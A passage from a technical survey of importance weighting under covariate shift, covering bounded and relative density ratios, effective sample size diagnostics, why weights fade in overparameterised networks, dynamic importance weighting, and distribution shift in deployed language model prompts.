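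Truncation can reduce the influence of the examples that matter. In the two-feature experiment with a standard deviation ratio of 0.75, Cortes and colleagues saw no change in performance until they capped the largest 1% of weights, which made it worse. They expect capping to help less when large weights are real than when they come from estimation errors. As an alternative, they sorted the examples by weight, divided them into groups and gave each example its group's average weight. They chose the number of groups by cross-validation, and the error fell faster than with the original weights.

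### Relative density ratios

Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, limit the weights by changing the denominator. They divide q(x) by the mixture a q(x) + (1 − a) p(x), which gives

w_a(x) = w(x) / (a w(x) + 1 − a).

This relative density ratio never exceeds 1/a. With a = 0.5, the two-type weights of 0.25 and 4 become 0.4 and 1.6, and the effective size of 100 examples rises from 31 to 64. This again introduces bias. Type B has half of the total weight instead of 80%, so the normalised risk estimate is 0.30 instead of 0.42.

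In this example, flattening with an exponent of 0.5 gives the same normalised weights as the relative ratio. But flattening starts from an estimate of the full ratio, so errors in that estimate carry over to the weights, while Yamada and colleagues estimate the relative ratio directly. Their method, RuLSIF, differs from uLSIF only in the matrix H, which averages products of kernels over a mixture of target and training inputs instead of over training inputs alone. The solution still comes from one linear system. The relative ratio is easier to estimate than the full ratio because it is smoother and has a lower maximum.

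They tested the method on recognising activities from the motion sensor of an iPod touch. The training set had 500 labelled examples from 20 existing users, and the target sample had 200 unlabelled examples from a new user. The table shows average accuracy for the new user over 100 runs.

| Task | No weights | Relative, a = 0.5 | Flattened, exponent 0.5 | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking or running | 80.3% | 88.9% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
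| Walking or cycling | 88.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 85.4% |
| Walking or taking a train | 98.5% | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.3% |

On the cycling task, full weights gave lower accuracy than no weights, and their accuracy varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.0 percentage points compared with 2.5. Relative weights had the highest average accuracy on all three tasks, but they beat flattened weights by less than one percentage point on two of them.

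The analyst still has to choose a. A value near 1 removes most of the correction: with a = 0.95, the weights 0.25 and 4 become 0.87 and 1.04. Yamada and colleagues found that this value also made their two-sample test worse at detecting some differences. (In their experiments on covariate shift they swap a and 1 − a, so a = 1 there means full weighting.)

Bounded weights also cannot make up for inputs missing from the training data. In the Gaussian example with 100 features and a = 0.5, about 62 of 10,000 training examples have a relative weight above 1. These examples lie on the edge of the training distribution nearest the target, but nearly all are still far from a typical target input.

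### Searching for a low-dimensional subspace

The methods in chapter 5 of Sugiyama and Kawanabe's book estimate the ratio only in the directions where the distributions differ. This makes estimation easier but does not make the true weights less variable. In the Gaussian example, the ratio depends only on the sum of the features. An analyst could therefore replace the 100 features with their sum and have a one-dimensional problem, but the average squared weight would still be 7 × 10¹⁰.

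Projection increases the effective sample size only by discarding part of the shift. Wang and Rudin (2017), in *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift*, search for a subspace of fewer than four dimensions, and often just one, that predicts the output well and keeps the squared weights small. They prove that projection never increases the average squared weight, but show that it can bias the estimated risk, as removing age would in the earlier disease example. Their bound on the bias is the product of two terms: how much the distribution of the discarded features changes given the kept features, and how much the loss varies when the kept features are fixed. If either term is zero, there is no bias.

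In a simulation with 12 features, the output depended on only two, and the projection introduced no bias. With 50 training examples, the average test loss was 0.16 with a one-dimensional projection and 0.26 for both unweighted training and ordinary weighting. In a second simulation, the projection caused severe bias. On real data, the method helped in some cases but not others. The search also uses weighted losses to choose the subspace, so unstable weights can make it choose a poor one.

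### Chains of intermediate distributions

Rhodes and colleagues address the density chasm by dividing one large shift into several small ones. They write the ratio as a product,

p₀/pₘ = (p₀/p₁) × (p₁/p₂) × … × (pₘ₋₁/pₘ),

where p₀ is the target, pₘ is the training distribution and the others lie between them. To create samples from the intermediate distributions, they pair target and training inputs at random and blend each pair in gradually changing proportions. They then train a classifier for each neighbouring pair of distributions and multiply the estimated ratios.

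In the Gaussian example with 100 features, the best classifier separates training from target inputs with an accuracy of 99.4%. If the chain moves the means in ten equal steps, neighbouring distributions are 0.125 nats apart, and the best classifier separates them with an accuracy of 60%. Each classifier then has many ambiguous inputs to learn the ratio from.

On the problem with two standard deviations, the chain was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier was with 100,000. In a test with up to 320 dimensions, the chain gave accurate estimates at about 80 nats, while the single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20 nats.

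The chain requires more computation, and the analyst must choose the number and spacing of the steps. Each classifier learns from inputs at its own stage of the chain, but the final product applies all the classifiers to the same input. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this mismatch harmful in their experiments, but they say it needs further study. The chain estimates the ratio more accurately but does not reduce the variance of the true weights, which is a more serious limit for reweighting.

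### Recent theory for unbounded ratios

Recent work replaces the assumption of a bounded ratio with conditions on how often large weights occur. In *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, Xu, Yu and Huang (2025) study neural network estimators when the weights have sub-exponential tails, meaning that the probability of a weight exceeding a given value falls at least exponentially as that value grows. For example, if training inputs have density e^(−x) and target inputs have density xe^(−x), for x above zero, the ratio is x, which is unbounded but meets the condition. For a ratio with smoothness β and d features, the mean squared error with n samples shrinks at the rate n^(−2β/(d+2β)), apart from logarithmic factors. This rate is nearly the best possible but slow in high dimensions. With β = 2 and ten features, halving the mean squared error takes about 11 times as much data.

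The same paper questions whether the weights are necessary. If a flexible regression converges to the true relation on the training distribution and the weights have sub-exponential tails, its squared error on the target exceeds its squared error on the training distribution by at most a factor of order log n, plus a small remainder. This extends an earlier result of Ge and colleagues from well-specified models to more flexible ones. In simulations, unweighted training sometimes beat weighted training, even when the weights came from the true density ratio.

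When the distributions are shifted normals, the weights have tails too heavy for the sub-exponential condition. Xu and colleagues therefore also prove a version for ratios that have a finite second moment and grow at most exponentially in the inputs, provided the inputs have light, roughly normal tails. The extra factor is then of order exp(c√log n) for some constant c. This grows more slowly than any power of n, but c can be large when the shift is large.

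*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) combines two of the earlier remedies. Its method estimates a relative ratio r, truncates it below 1/a and converts it back to an ordinary ratio with the formula (1 − a)r/(1 − ar). The theory requires the average of w^m to be finite for some m above 2. The guaranteed error in the weights then shrinks at the rate

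n^(−(1 − 4/m) × ι/(2ι+1)),

where ι measures the smoothness of the relative ratio. The exponent shows that the guarantee improves with more data only if m is above 4.

Even when every moment is finite, the constants can be enormous. In the Gaussian example with ten features, the average of w⁸ is e⁷⁰, though this is only a guide to scale because the theorem covers only bounded input regions. Regression also needs many more unlabelled inputs than labelled examples to reach a nearly optimal rate at every level of smoothness the theory covers. With ι = 1, the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution must grow like the labelled sample size to the power 1.5. If the constants were 1, a sample of 10,000 labelled examples would need a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution. The authors acknowledge that regularisation, truncation and the final conversion all leave some bias in the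 weights.

### Warning signs

An analyst should calculate the effective sample size before training. If it is only a few dozen, a handful of examples will largely determine the result. Sanz-Alonso suggests another version for cases where the second moment is infinite. With weights vᵢ that sum to 1, it is

n / exp(Σᵢ vᵢ log(n vᵢ)).

This version depends less on the largest weights. In the Gaussian example with ten features, it gives about 2,900 out of 10,000 instead of 820.

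The effective sample size can be large even when the weighted estimate is unreliable, because it is calculated only from the weights in the sample. The estimated standard error of the weighted loss has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this standard error estimate will probably fall below any fixed tolerance before the sample exceeds a size that does not depend on how far apart the distributions are. In one of their examples, the training input is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target input is the same count for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small for samples of up to a million, even when the actual error was much larger.

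They recommend monitoring the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, and suggest a threshold such as 0.01. In a typical sample of 10,000 from the Gaussian example, this share is about 1% with ten features and about 40% with 100. An analyst with only one training set can calculate the share for that set, but a single value is noisier than an average.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also give a counterexample to their own check. Suppose the training distribution is uniform over a million possible inputs, and the target distribution puts just over half of its probability on one of them. About 99% of training samples of size 10,000 do not contain that input. Every weight in such a sample is 0.5, so the effective sample size is 10,000 and the largest weight's share of the total is 0.0001. The only warning sign is that the weights average 0.5 instead of 1.

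## Reweighting in deep neural networks

Unstable importance weights can have too much influence on a fitted model, but in a large neural network trained for long enough, the weights may make almost no difference. The 2012 books assume a misspecified model, which has to make errors somewhere, and the weights determine where those errors fall. A network with more parameters than training examples can often fit every example, leaving no training errors to move. A model with zero loss on every training example minimises the weighted loss for any set of importance weights.

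Such a network may still do badly on the target. Many networks fit the same training examples but disagree on other inputs. The training algorithm determines which of these networks results, and weights can help only if they influence the result.

### A two-point example

Most classifiers minimise the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), or cross-entropy, its version for several classes. Here z is the model's output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1, so it is positive when the model is right. The loss approaches zero as z grows but never reaches it. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, therefore keeps increasing z even after the model classifies every training example correctly.

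Suppose the training data are a negative example at x = −1 with a weight of 0.25 and a positive example at x = 1 with a weight of 4. The model θx + b has its boundary at x = −b/θ. Once θ is large, the weighted loss is close to

4e^(−(θ+b)) + 0.25e^(−(θ−b)).

For any given θ, this is lowest when b = ½ log 16, or about 1.39. The weights therefore fix b, but θ grows without limit, so the boundary approaches 0, the midpoint between the examples. Equal weights give the same final boundary. With the unequal weights, the boundary is at −0.28 when θ is 5, −0.14 when θ is 10 and −0.07 when θ is 20, so the prediction for an input at −0.2 changes from positive to negative during training. The change is slow because θ grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. θ takes about 150 times as many steps to reach 10 as to reach 5.

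Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved more generally that, when a linear boundary can separate the data, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training examples. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* why weights do not affect this limit. Giving an example a whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating it. Weights of 1 and 16 are equivalent to having 16 copies of the positive example at x = 1, but the gap between the classes still runs from −1 to 1.

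### Byrd and Lipton's experiments

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether practical networks behave the same way. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They tried 17 ratios of class weights, from 256:1 to 1:256, with nine random initialisations for each, and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data.

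The share of test images that the network classified as dogs depended strongly on the importance weights early in training, but showed no clear relation to them after many epochs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a given test image, compared with 78% of networks that had the same importance weights but different initialisations. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine runs, which remove some random variation. Even so, weights this extreme would have caused much more disagreement if they had kept their early effect.

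The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, where the task is to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. It faded even after they gave 5% of the cat and dog images the wrong label, because the network could still fit every training label.

Changes to the training procedure had different results:

| Training procedure | Effect of the weights after long training |
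|---|---|
| Standard | No clear effect |
| L2 regularisation | Some effect remains |
| Dropout | No clear effect |
| Residual network with batch normalisation | Some effect remains |
| Residual network without batch normalisation | Effect fades |

L2 regularisation penalises large parameters, so in the two-point example it would keep θ finite and the boundary would stop short of 0. Dropout switches off hidden units at random during training but does not limit the size of the parameters. Batch normalisation rescales values inside the network. Byrd and Lipton could not explain why it preserved some of the effect of weighting, since the last layer's parameters still became large.

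With L2 regularisation, the effect of a given weight depends on the strength of the penalty, so regularisation does not fully solve the problem. In the two-point example, the same weights move the boundary by 0.28 or by 0.07, depending on where the penalty stops θ, and the density ratio does not indicate which shift is right. Removing examples of one class, by contrast, clearly changed the networks' predictions, and Byrd and Lipton suggest this as an alternative to weighting when the training set is large.

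The experiments are limited as evidence about covariate shift in practice. They tested label shift, because the weights depended on the class and not on the input. The effect of the weights also took much longer to disappear than most training runs last. With the most extreme weights, the effect on BERT lasted more than 100 epochs, while users typically fine-tune it for three or four.

Vo and Truong (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment and found that the effect of weighting faded by about epoch 230. They also tested covariate shift, but all their models reached only about 50% validation accuracy on a two-class task, so the comparison provides no evidence about weighting.

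### Weights change the speed of training

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain the fading effect mathematically. For separable data and a linear model, they show that after t steps the distance between the model's direction and the widest-margin direction is at most a constant times

(log n + KL(p*‖w) + M) / (γ* log t).

Here γ* is the widest margin, and the weights lie between 1/M and M before they are rescaled to sum to 1. The vector p* measures how much each training example contributes to the widest-margin boundary, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p* and the weights. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how quickly the model approaches the boundary but not which boundary it approaches. Training is fastest when the largest weights are on the examples nearest the boundary, which are not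 necessarily the most common ones in the target.

If the data are not linearly separable, the importance weights determine a unique finite solution on the part that no linear boundary can separate, and their effect there is permanent. Xu and colleagues show that when a non-linear network without bias terms separates the data and regularisation is very weak, the margin approaches its largest possible value whatever the importance weights.

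The theory also requires every weight to be above zero. A weight of zero removes an example, which can move the widest-margin boundary if that example was among the nearest to it. This is consistent with Byrd and Lipton's finding that removing examples worked when weighting them did not.

Covariate shift can still harm a network on which importance weights have no lasting effect. Xu and colleagues bound the network's target error by the sum of two main terms. The first is the weighted share of training examples with a margin below some value γ, and the second is proportional to √E_p[w²]/(γ√n). The bound therefore also loosens as the average squared weight, which determines the effective sample size, increases. If the network fits every example with a margin of at least γ, the first term is zero, and weighting can improve the bound only by producing a wider margin within the available training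 time.

### Losses with heavier tails

Wang and colleagues argue that the loss function, not the size of the network, causes the fading effect. With an exponential tail, multiplying an example's loss by 16 has the same effect as reducing z by log 16, about 2.8. This matters when z is 5 but not when it is 500. They propose a loss that falls like 1/z^α instead. With α = 1, multiplying the loss by 16 has the same effect as dividing z by 16, which matters however large z becomes.

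For linear models and separable data, gradient descent on this loss converges to the direction θ that minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ / (yᵢ xᵢ·θ)^α,

among directions that classify every training example correctly. In the two-point example with α = 1, the boundary settles at about −0.43 instead of returning to 0.

In experiments with neural networks on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 and on photographs of celebrities, the new loss raised test accuracy by up to 9 percentage points over weighted cross-entropy. However, the theoretical guarantee requires a larger weight on the rarer class than the density ratio gives. For two classes in a ratio of τ to 1 and a balanced target, that weight is about τ³ instead of τ, so a ratio of 10 to 1 requires a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10. In the same setting, which has many more features than examples, the widest-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8.

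### Early stopping and retraining the last layer

Recent work has focused on when ordinary weighted losses still have an effect. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the rare digits from each other at step 183. With weights, it learned all these distinctions more evenly, by about step 70. These results were measured on the training examples, so they show faster fitting but not necessarily better predictions on new data.

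Their theoretical model, which replaces the network's features with freely adjustable vectors and uses squared loss, explains the order. The model learns to separate the common classes about √R times as fast as the rare ones, where R is the imbalance ratio. For R = 10, that is about 3.2 times as fast. Weighting classes in inverse proportion to the square root of their frequency makes the two speeds equal, but training reaches the same solution with or without these weights.

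Another approach is to keep a trained network's features and retrain only its last layer. A single layer often cannot separate the retraining data, so weights keep their effect. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculate the weight that minimises the error of the worse-predicted class. For normally distributed features, squared loss and a rare class with share π, it is

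r + (r − 1) × δ/(2π − δ),

where r = (1 − π)/π is the usual weight and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples. With 500 features, 2,500 examples and a rare class of 20%, the best weight is 7 instead of 4. If δ exceeds 2π, no weight can make the two classes' errors equal. Experiments with a ResNet-34 image classifier also showed that larger values of δ required larger weights.

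These results largely reconcile the earlier disagreement. If a network is trained with cross-entropy until it fits every example by a wide margin, positive weights have little lasting effect. They have an effect if training stops earlier, if regularisation limits the parameters, if the loss has a heavier tail or if the trainable layer cannot separate the data. In each of these cases, the best weight depends on how the analyst trains the network. For a class ten times rarer than the other, Wang and colleagues' theory suggests a weight of about 1,000, Stromberg and colleagues' formula gives 21 when δ is 0.1, and a weight of about 3.2 gives equal learning speeds in Zhao and Thrampoulidis' model.

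The analyst can still use importance-weighted cross-validation to choose a stopping time or penalty, because its proof covers any model, including one that the training weights did not affect. The 2025 and 2026 experiments used image classifiers much smaller than current language models, so they provide little direct evidence about weighting in models that large.

### Dynamic importance weighting

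Even where weights have an effect, estimating them from raw images is difficult. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020), co-written by Sugiyama, describes a circular problem. Good weights require useful features, which come from a well-trained classifier, but training that classifier requires good weights. The paper's method, dynamic importance weighting, alternates between updating the weights and updating the classifier.

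The algorithm requires a small labelled sample from the target. At each step, it takes a small batch of training examples and a batch of labelled target examples, and calculates the network's loss on each example. It then uses kernel mean matching (KMM) to find weights that make the distribution of training losses match the distribution of target losses, and holds these weights fixed while it updates the network. Suppose half the training losses are near 0.2 and half are near 3, while 90% of the target losses are near 0.2 and the rest are near 3. The weights are then about 1.8 for the low-loss training examples and 0.2 for the others.

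These weights do not equal the density ratio in general, because two very different examples can have the same loss. Another version of the method matches hidden-layer features within each class, which gives the correct ratio if the features preserve all the information in the input. However, a batch may contain too few examples of each class for this matching.

Because the target sample has labels, the weights can depend on y as well as x, so they can correct some conditional shifts. The main experiments replaced some training labels with wrong ones. If 40% of the labels are wrong, the weight should be 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 for a correctly labelled example and 0 for a mislabelled one. Weights near zero effectively remove examples, so they can affect even a network that fits every training example. The table shows test accuracy with 40% label noise and 1,000 correctly labelled examples.

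| Dataset | KMM on raw images | Fixed weights from a pretrained network | Dynamic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (10 types of clothing) | 80.5% | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 types of object) | 44.3% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 types of object) | 10.6% | 47.4% | 53.7% |

Using the network's losses accounted for most of the improvement, and updating the weights during training added several points on the two harder datasets.

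The benefit was much smaller when only the class proportions changed. In one Fashion-MNIST experiment, two of the ten classes had a hundredth as many training examples as the others. Accuracy was 83.5% without weights, 83.3% with the exact weights and 84.0% with dynamic weights, but results varied by one to two points between runs. The exact weights did not help, which is consistent with Byrd and Lipton's finding.

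The original algorithm was slow because it solved a KMM problem for every batch. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the previous weights with one or a few gradient steps, and adds versions based on KLIEP and least-squares fitting. This made training practical on ImageNet-1K, a dataset of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With 40% label noise and 20,000 correctly labelled images, a ResNet-18 network reached 57.7% accuracy without weights and 65.9% with the KLIEP version. Training on the correct labels alone gave 11.6%. The comparison did not include training on the noisy labels and then fine-tuning on the correct ones, so it does not show that weighting is the best use of those 20,000 labels.

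### Generalised importance weighting

Dynamic weighting still requires the training and test distributions to overlap. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four relations between the supports of the two distributions, meaning the sets of examples that can occur in each.

| Relation | Types in training | Types in target | Result of ordinary weighting |
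|---|---|---|---|
| Equal supports | A, B | A, B | Correct target risk |
| Training support is wider | A, B, C | A, B | Correct target risk |
| Target support is wider | A, B | A, B, C | Omits the loss on C |
| Partial overlap | A, B | B, C | Omits the loss on C |

They illustrate the third case with points in a two-by-two grid of squares. The training data fill the two squares on the left, with red points above and blue points below, while the target fills all four. The squares on the right have the same colours as their neighbours on the left in the first version, and the reverse in the second. The training examples are the same in both versions, and each has a true weight of ½. Weighted training gives a horizontal boundary, which is correct in the first version but no better than guessing in the second. Only labels from the right-hand squares can show which version is true.

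Generalised importance weighting therefore splits the target into a part that the training data cover, with share α, and an uncovered part. It minimises

α × (weighted training loss) + (1 − α) × (average loss on labelled examples from the uncovered part).

The weights apply to the covered part alone, so they average 1. In the earlier example where a fifth of the target was type C, the weighted loss on A and B was 0.40. If labelled examples show a loss of 0.60 on C, the estimated target risk is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.44. (The paper's formula uses the full density ratio, which would count α twice, but its algorithm estimates the weights from covered examples only.)

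The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train the network briefly on the training data and use a hidden layer as a source of features.
2. Fit a one-class support vector machine, which learns the region where the training features lie, and use it to score each labelled target example.
3. Put high-scoring examples in the covered set and the rest in the uncovered set. The covered share estimates α.
4. For each batch, estimate dynamic weights from the covered set, add the ordinary loss on the uncovered set and update the network.

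In one experiment, the network had to tell odd from even handwritten digits. The training data contained only the digits 0 to 3, the target contained all ten, and the labelled target sample had two examples of each digit. The algorithm correctly estimated α as 0.4. In other experiments, either the training digits were all red while the target digits were red, green or blue, or the training images contained only two of the five classes in each broader category. The method generally did better than ordinary dynamic weighting, and better than pretraining on the training data and then training on the labelled target sample.

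In these experiments, the correct weights were equal for all training examples, so weighting had nothing to correct. The advantage over ordinary weighting came from the labeled examples in the uncovered part, which were just 12 digits in the odd-and-even task.

A test of splitting errors supports this explanation. With 20% label noise in the odd-and-even task, accuracy was 94.6%. When Fang and colleagues moved 70% of the uncovered examples into the covered set, where their labels affected the weights but no longer trained the network directly, accuracy fell to 86.8%. When they moved 70% of the covered examples into the uncovered set, it fell only to 93.6%.

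Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the labelled sample must come from exactly the target distribution and cannot be very small. Their method uses the uncovered examples for both training and validation, which can hide overfitting and inflate measured performance on the uncovered part. It also leaves out any input type missing from both the training data and the labelled sample.

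## Whether the assumptions hold when large language models are deployed

In a language model deployment, the input x consists of the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results the model reads before it responds. The output y is a good response. Reweighting requires a sample of target inputs, training data that cover them, and the same right answer to each input in training and deployment. All three are doubtful for a general-purpose assistant, which also has no single training distribution because developers train it in several ways.

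### A target that responds to the model

The density ratio has one target distribution q in its numerator, but people change what they ask once they see what a model can do. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two models that draft emails. Each has 100 users, who all begin with a routine request. Users who get an unusable draft leave. Those who get a usable but generic draft make another routine request, and those who get an excellent draft try something difficult, such as an email raising a concern about their team's direction.

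| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable drafts, routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Usable drafts, difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Second requests that are routine | 80 | 10 |
| Second requests that are difficult | 10 | 80 |
| Usable drafts, all second requests | 83.3% | 72.2% |

The new model is at least as good on both kinds of request, but its success rate on second requests is 11 points lower because users trust it with harder work.

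Before releasing the new model, an analyst could use only the old model's traffic as a target sample. On those 80 routine and 10 difficult requests, the new model would succeed 87.8% of the time. Even weighting that matched this sample perfectly would therefore overestimate the model's real success rate by almost 16 percentage points.

Li distinguishes two ways to compare models. A fixed benchmark tests both on the same prompts, while a live trial that randomly assigns users to models tests each on the prompts it attracts. Importance-weighted cross-validation resembles the benchmark because it applies the same weights to every candidate. Li proves that the two comparisons favour the same model if its advantage on shared prompts is large enough relative to how far the prompts shift and how unevenly the new model performs across them. Feedback between users and the model can also make estimates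 noisier. In Li's simplified setting, longer conversations reduce the variance if this feedback is weak but increase it exponentially if it is strong.

Researchers call this kind of feedback performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes the target as D(θ), the distribution that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. Each candidate model has its own density ratio, which the analyst cannot estimate from data before deploying that model. Deployment can also change the outcomes for given inputs, as the standard formulation described in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) allows. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, also account for changes that would have happened without the model.

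An experiment with image generators suggests that users can react strongly to a change of model. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing at least ten prompts. People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the picture than those using the older DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 prompts through DALL-E 3 produced only 51% of this improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts for the better model.

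Users' habits may be more stable over months. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot over six months of 2024. Across all users, simple factual lookups fell from 62% of tasks to 49%, and text generation rose from 6% to 12%. Individual users changed very little, and most of the shift in the target distribution came from new users with different habits. Some kinds of use are steadier. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) found no significant change over time in how often users of one public chat service sought answers to subjective personal questions.

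When the data keep shifting after deployment, a model can be updated continuously, and Sugiyama's 2023 slides cover online methods for doing this. Faster shifts call for larger updates, so one method runs several learners with different step sizes and combines them. Its guarantee covers linear models when only the class proportions change. Sugiyama also warned that updating a system immediately after receiving new data is dangerous, because the data can be malicious. He suggested periodic updates, from daily to monthly, or keeping the latest data in a temporary memory, such as the roughly 4,000 tokens that ChatGPT could then read at once. Current systems can hold far more, so an operator can often supply new information in the prompt without changing the model's parameters.

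### Coverage of long texts and agent histories

Small differences between the training and target distributions add up over the length of a text. If the target differs from training by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.02 nats per token, the two distributions over 1,000-token prompts differ by 20 nats. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, reweighting would then take about 490 million prompts, even if the weights were known exactly.

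Agents carry out tasks by calling tools and reading the results, so their own actions determine what they read next. If a new model is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of the 20 actions in a history, the density ratio for the whole history is 2²⁰, or about a million. If the new model has a tool that the old one lacked, the old logs contain no histories that use it, and the ratio for such histories is undefined.

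Sugiyama states in his slides that the training domain must cover the test domain. For test domains that extend beyond the training data, he listed two alternatives, matching the input distributions and transferring the mechanism that generated the data, and said both needed further development. The earlier warning from Johansson and colleagues applies to matching, because two samples can look alike after a transformation that removes relevant information.

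In practice, analysts compare kinds of prompts instead of exact texts. They convert each prompt to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and check whether the two samples contain similar embeddings in similar proportions.

### The LENS study

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses this approach to measure how prompts differ across time, users and places. Its framework, LENS, uses 479,000 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They come from WildChat, a public dataset whose creators offered free access to OpenAI models in exchange for the transcripts.

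Seegmiller and Preum kept the first prompt and response from each conversation. They divided the data into 12 consecutive periods, into eight user groups based on how early users joined and how much they wrote, and into nine places, including California, Paris and Tokyo. Pairing training data from one part with test prompts from another gave 192 settings.

They fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. In each setting, they compared the model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data from the target part. Both answered the same 100 target prompts, and GPT-4o judged which response was better or declared a tie.

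The researchers measured shift mainly with MAUVE, a score computed by grouping the embeddings and comparing how common each group is in the two samples. It is close to 1 for similar samples and close to 0 for very different ones. Random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96.

| Split | Settings | MAUVE | Comparisons lost to the oracle | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
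| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The average loss rate, the share of comparisons that a model lost to one tuned on target data, is 73%. This does not mean that ability fell by 73%, because a model whose answers were slightly worse on 73% of prompts would get the same score as one whose answers to those prompts were useless.

The average also combines very different results. Across time, the model trained on older data was only modestly worse than the oracle, partly because the oracle's data came from all periods up to the target, including those the other model trained on. For user groups and places, the oracle trained only on data from the target group or place.

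The loss rate for user groups was almost twice the rate for time, even though prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike by MAUVE score. Reused templates may have contributed to the higher rate. Seegmiller and Preum kept only unique prompts, but they noticed that heavy users often reused the same template, so an oracle could have trained on near-copies of its test prompts. Within the place splits, greater similarity was associated with better results. Prompts from Tokyo had a MAUVE score of 0.54 with those from California, and a model trained on the Tokyo prompts lost 77% of comparisons on the California prompts, compared with the average of 88%.

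LENS shows that prompts vary widely and that a fine-tuning set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts from one group may serve another group poorly. It does not test frontier models, whose training is much larger and more varied, or check whether importance weights would have reduced the losses. WildChat is also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson found that its users most resemble the heaviest users of Copilot and that some of its traffic looks like automated requests.

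### When the same text needs a different answer

The assumption that the right answer stays the same is reasonable for arithmetic and most translation. It fails for "Who is the prime minister?" after an election, and for "Can I still return my order?" after a shop shortens its returns period. Developers also change which requests a model should refuse, so a response that was correct in last year's training data may be wrong now.

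An operator can prevent some of these changes by adding the missing information to the prompt. If the prompt includes the date of purchase, today's date and the current returns policy, the text again determines the right answer. However, a prompt with a new policy is less similar to the training prompts, which weakens overlap.

An analyst who used a chatbot's logged responses as labels could mistake a change in the chatbot for a change in the right answer. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that chatbots' answers to the same questions drifted over several weeks, although waiting a month made less difference than switching to another chatbot. Possible causes of the drift include model updates and changes in public knowledge.

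### Variables missing from the text representation

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, calculate how far off a risk estimate can be when the weights omit a relevant variable. The variable may be outside the text, such as the writer's identity, or it may be in the text but lost when a model converts the text X into a representation h(X). The analyst can then estimate only q(h)/p(h), and weights based on that ratio can miss a conditional shift.

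Their bound applies to a doubly robust estimate, which combines the weights with a model that predicts the loss. Apart from sampling and fitting errors, it is

|estimated risk − target risk| ≤ ρ C_Y C_D σ ν.

The terms are:

- σ² is the average squared error, over the training distribution, in predicting the loss from h(X).
- ν² is the average squared weight, which also determines the effective sample size.
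- C_Y² is the share of σ² that the omitted variables would explain.
- C_D² is the proportional increase in the average squared weight if the weights included the omitted variables.
- ρ measures how closely the effect of the omitted variables on the loss matches their effect on the weights. It is large if inputs with unexpectedly high losses are also the ones that become more common in the target.

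The analyst can estimate σ and ν from data but must assume values for the other terms, which depend on unrecorded variables. To guide these assumptions, the analyst can remove some known features, treat them as the omitted variables and measure their effect.

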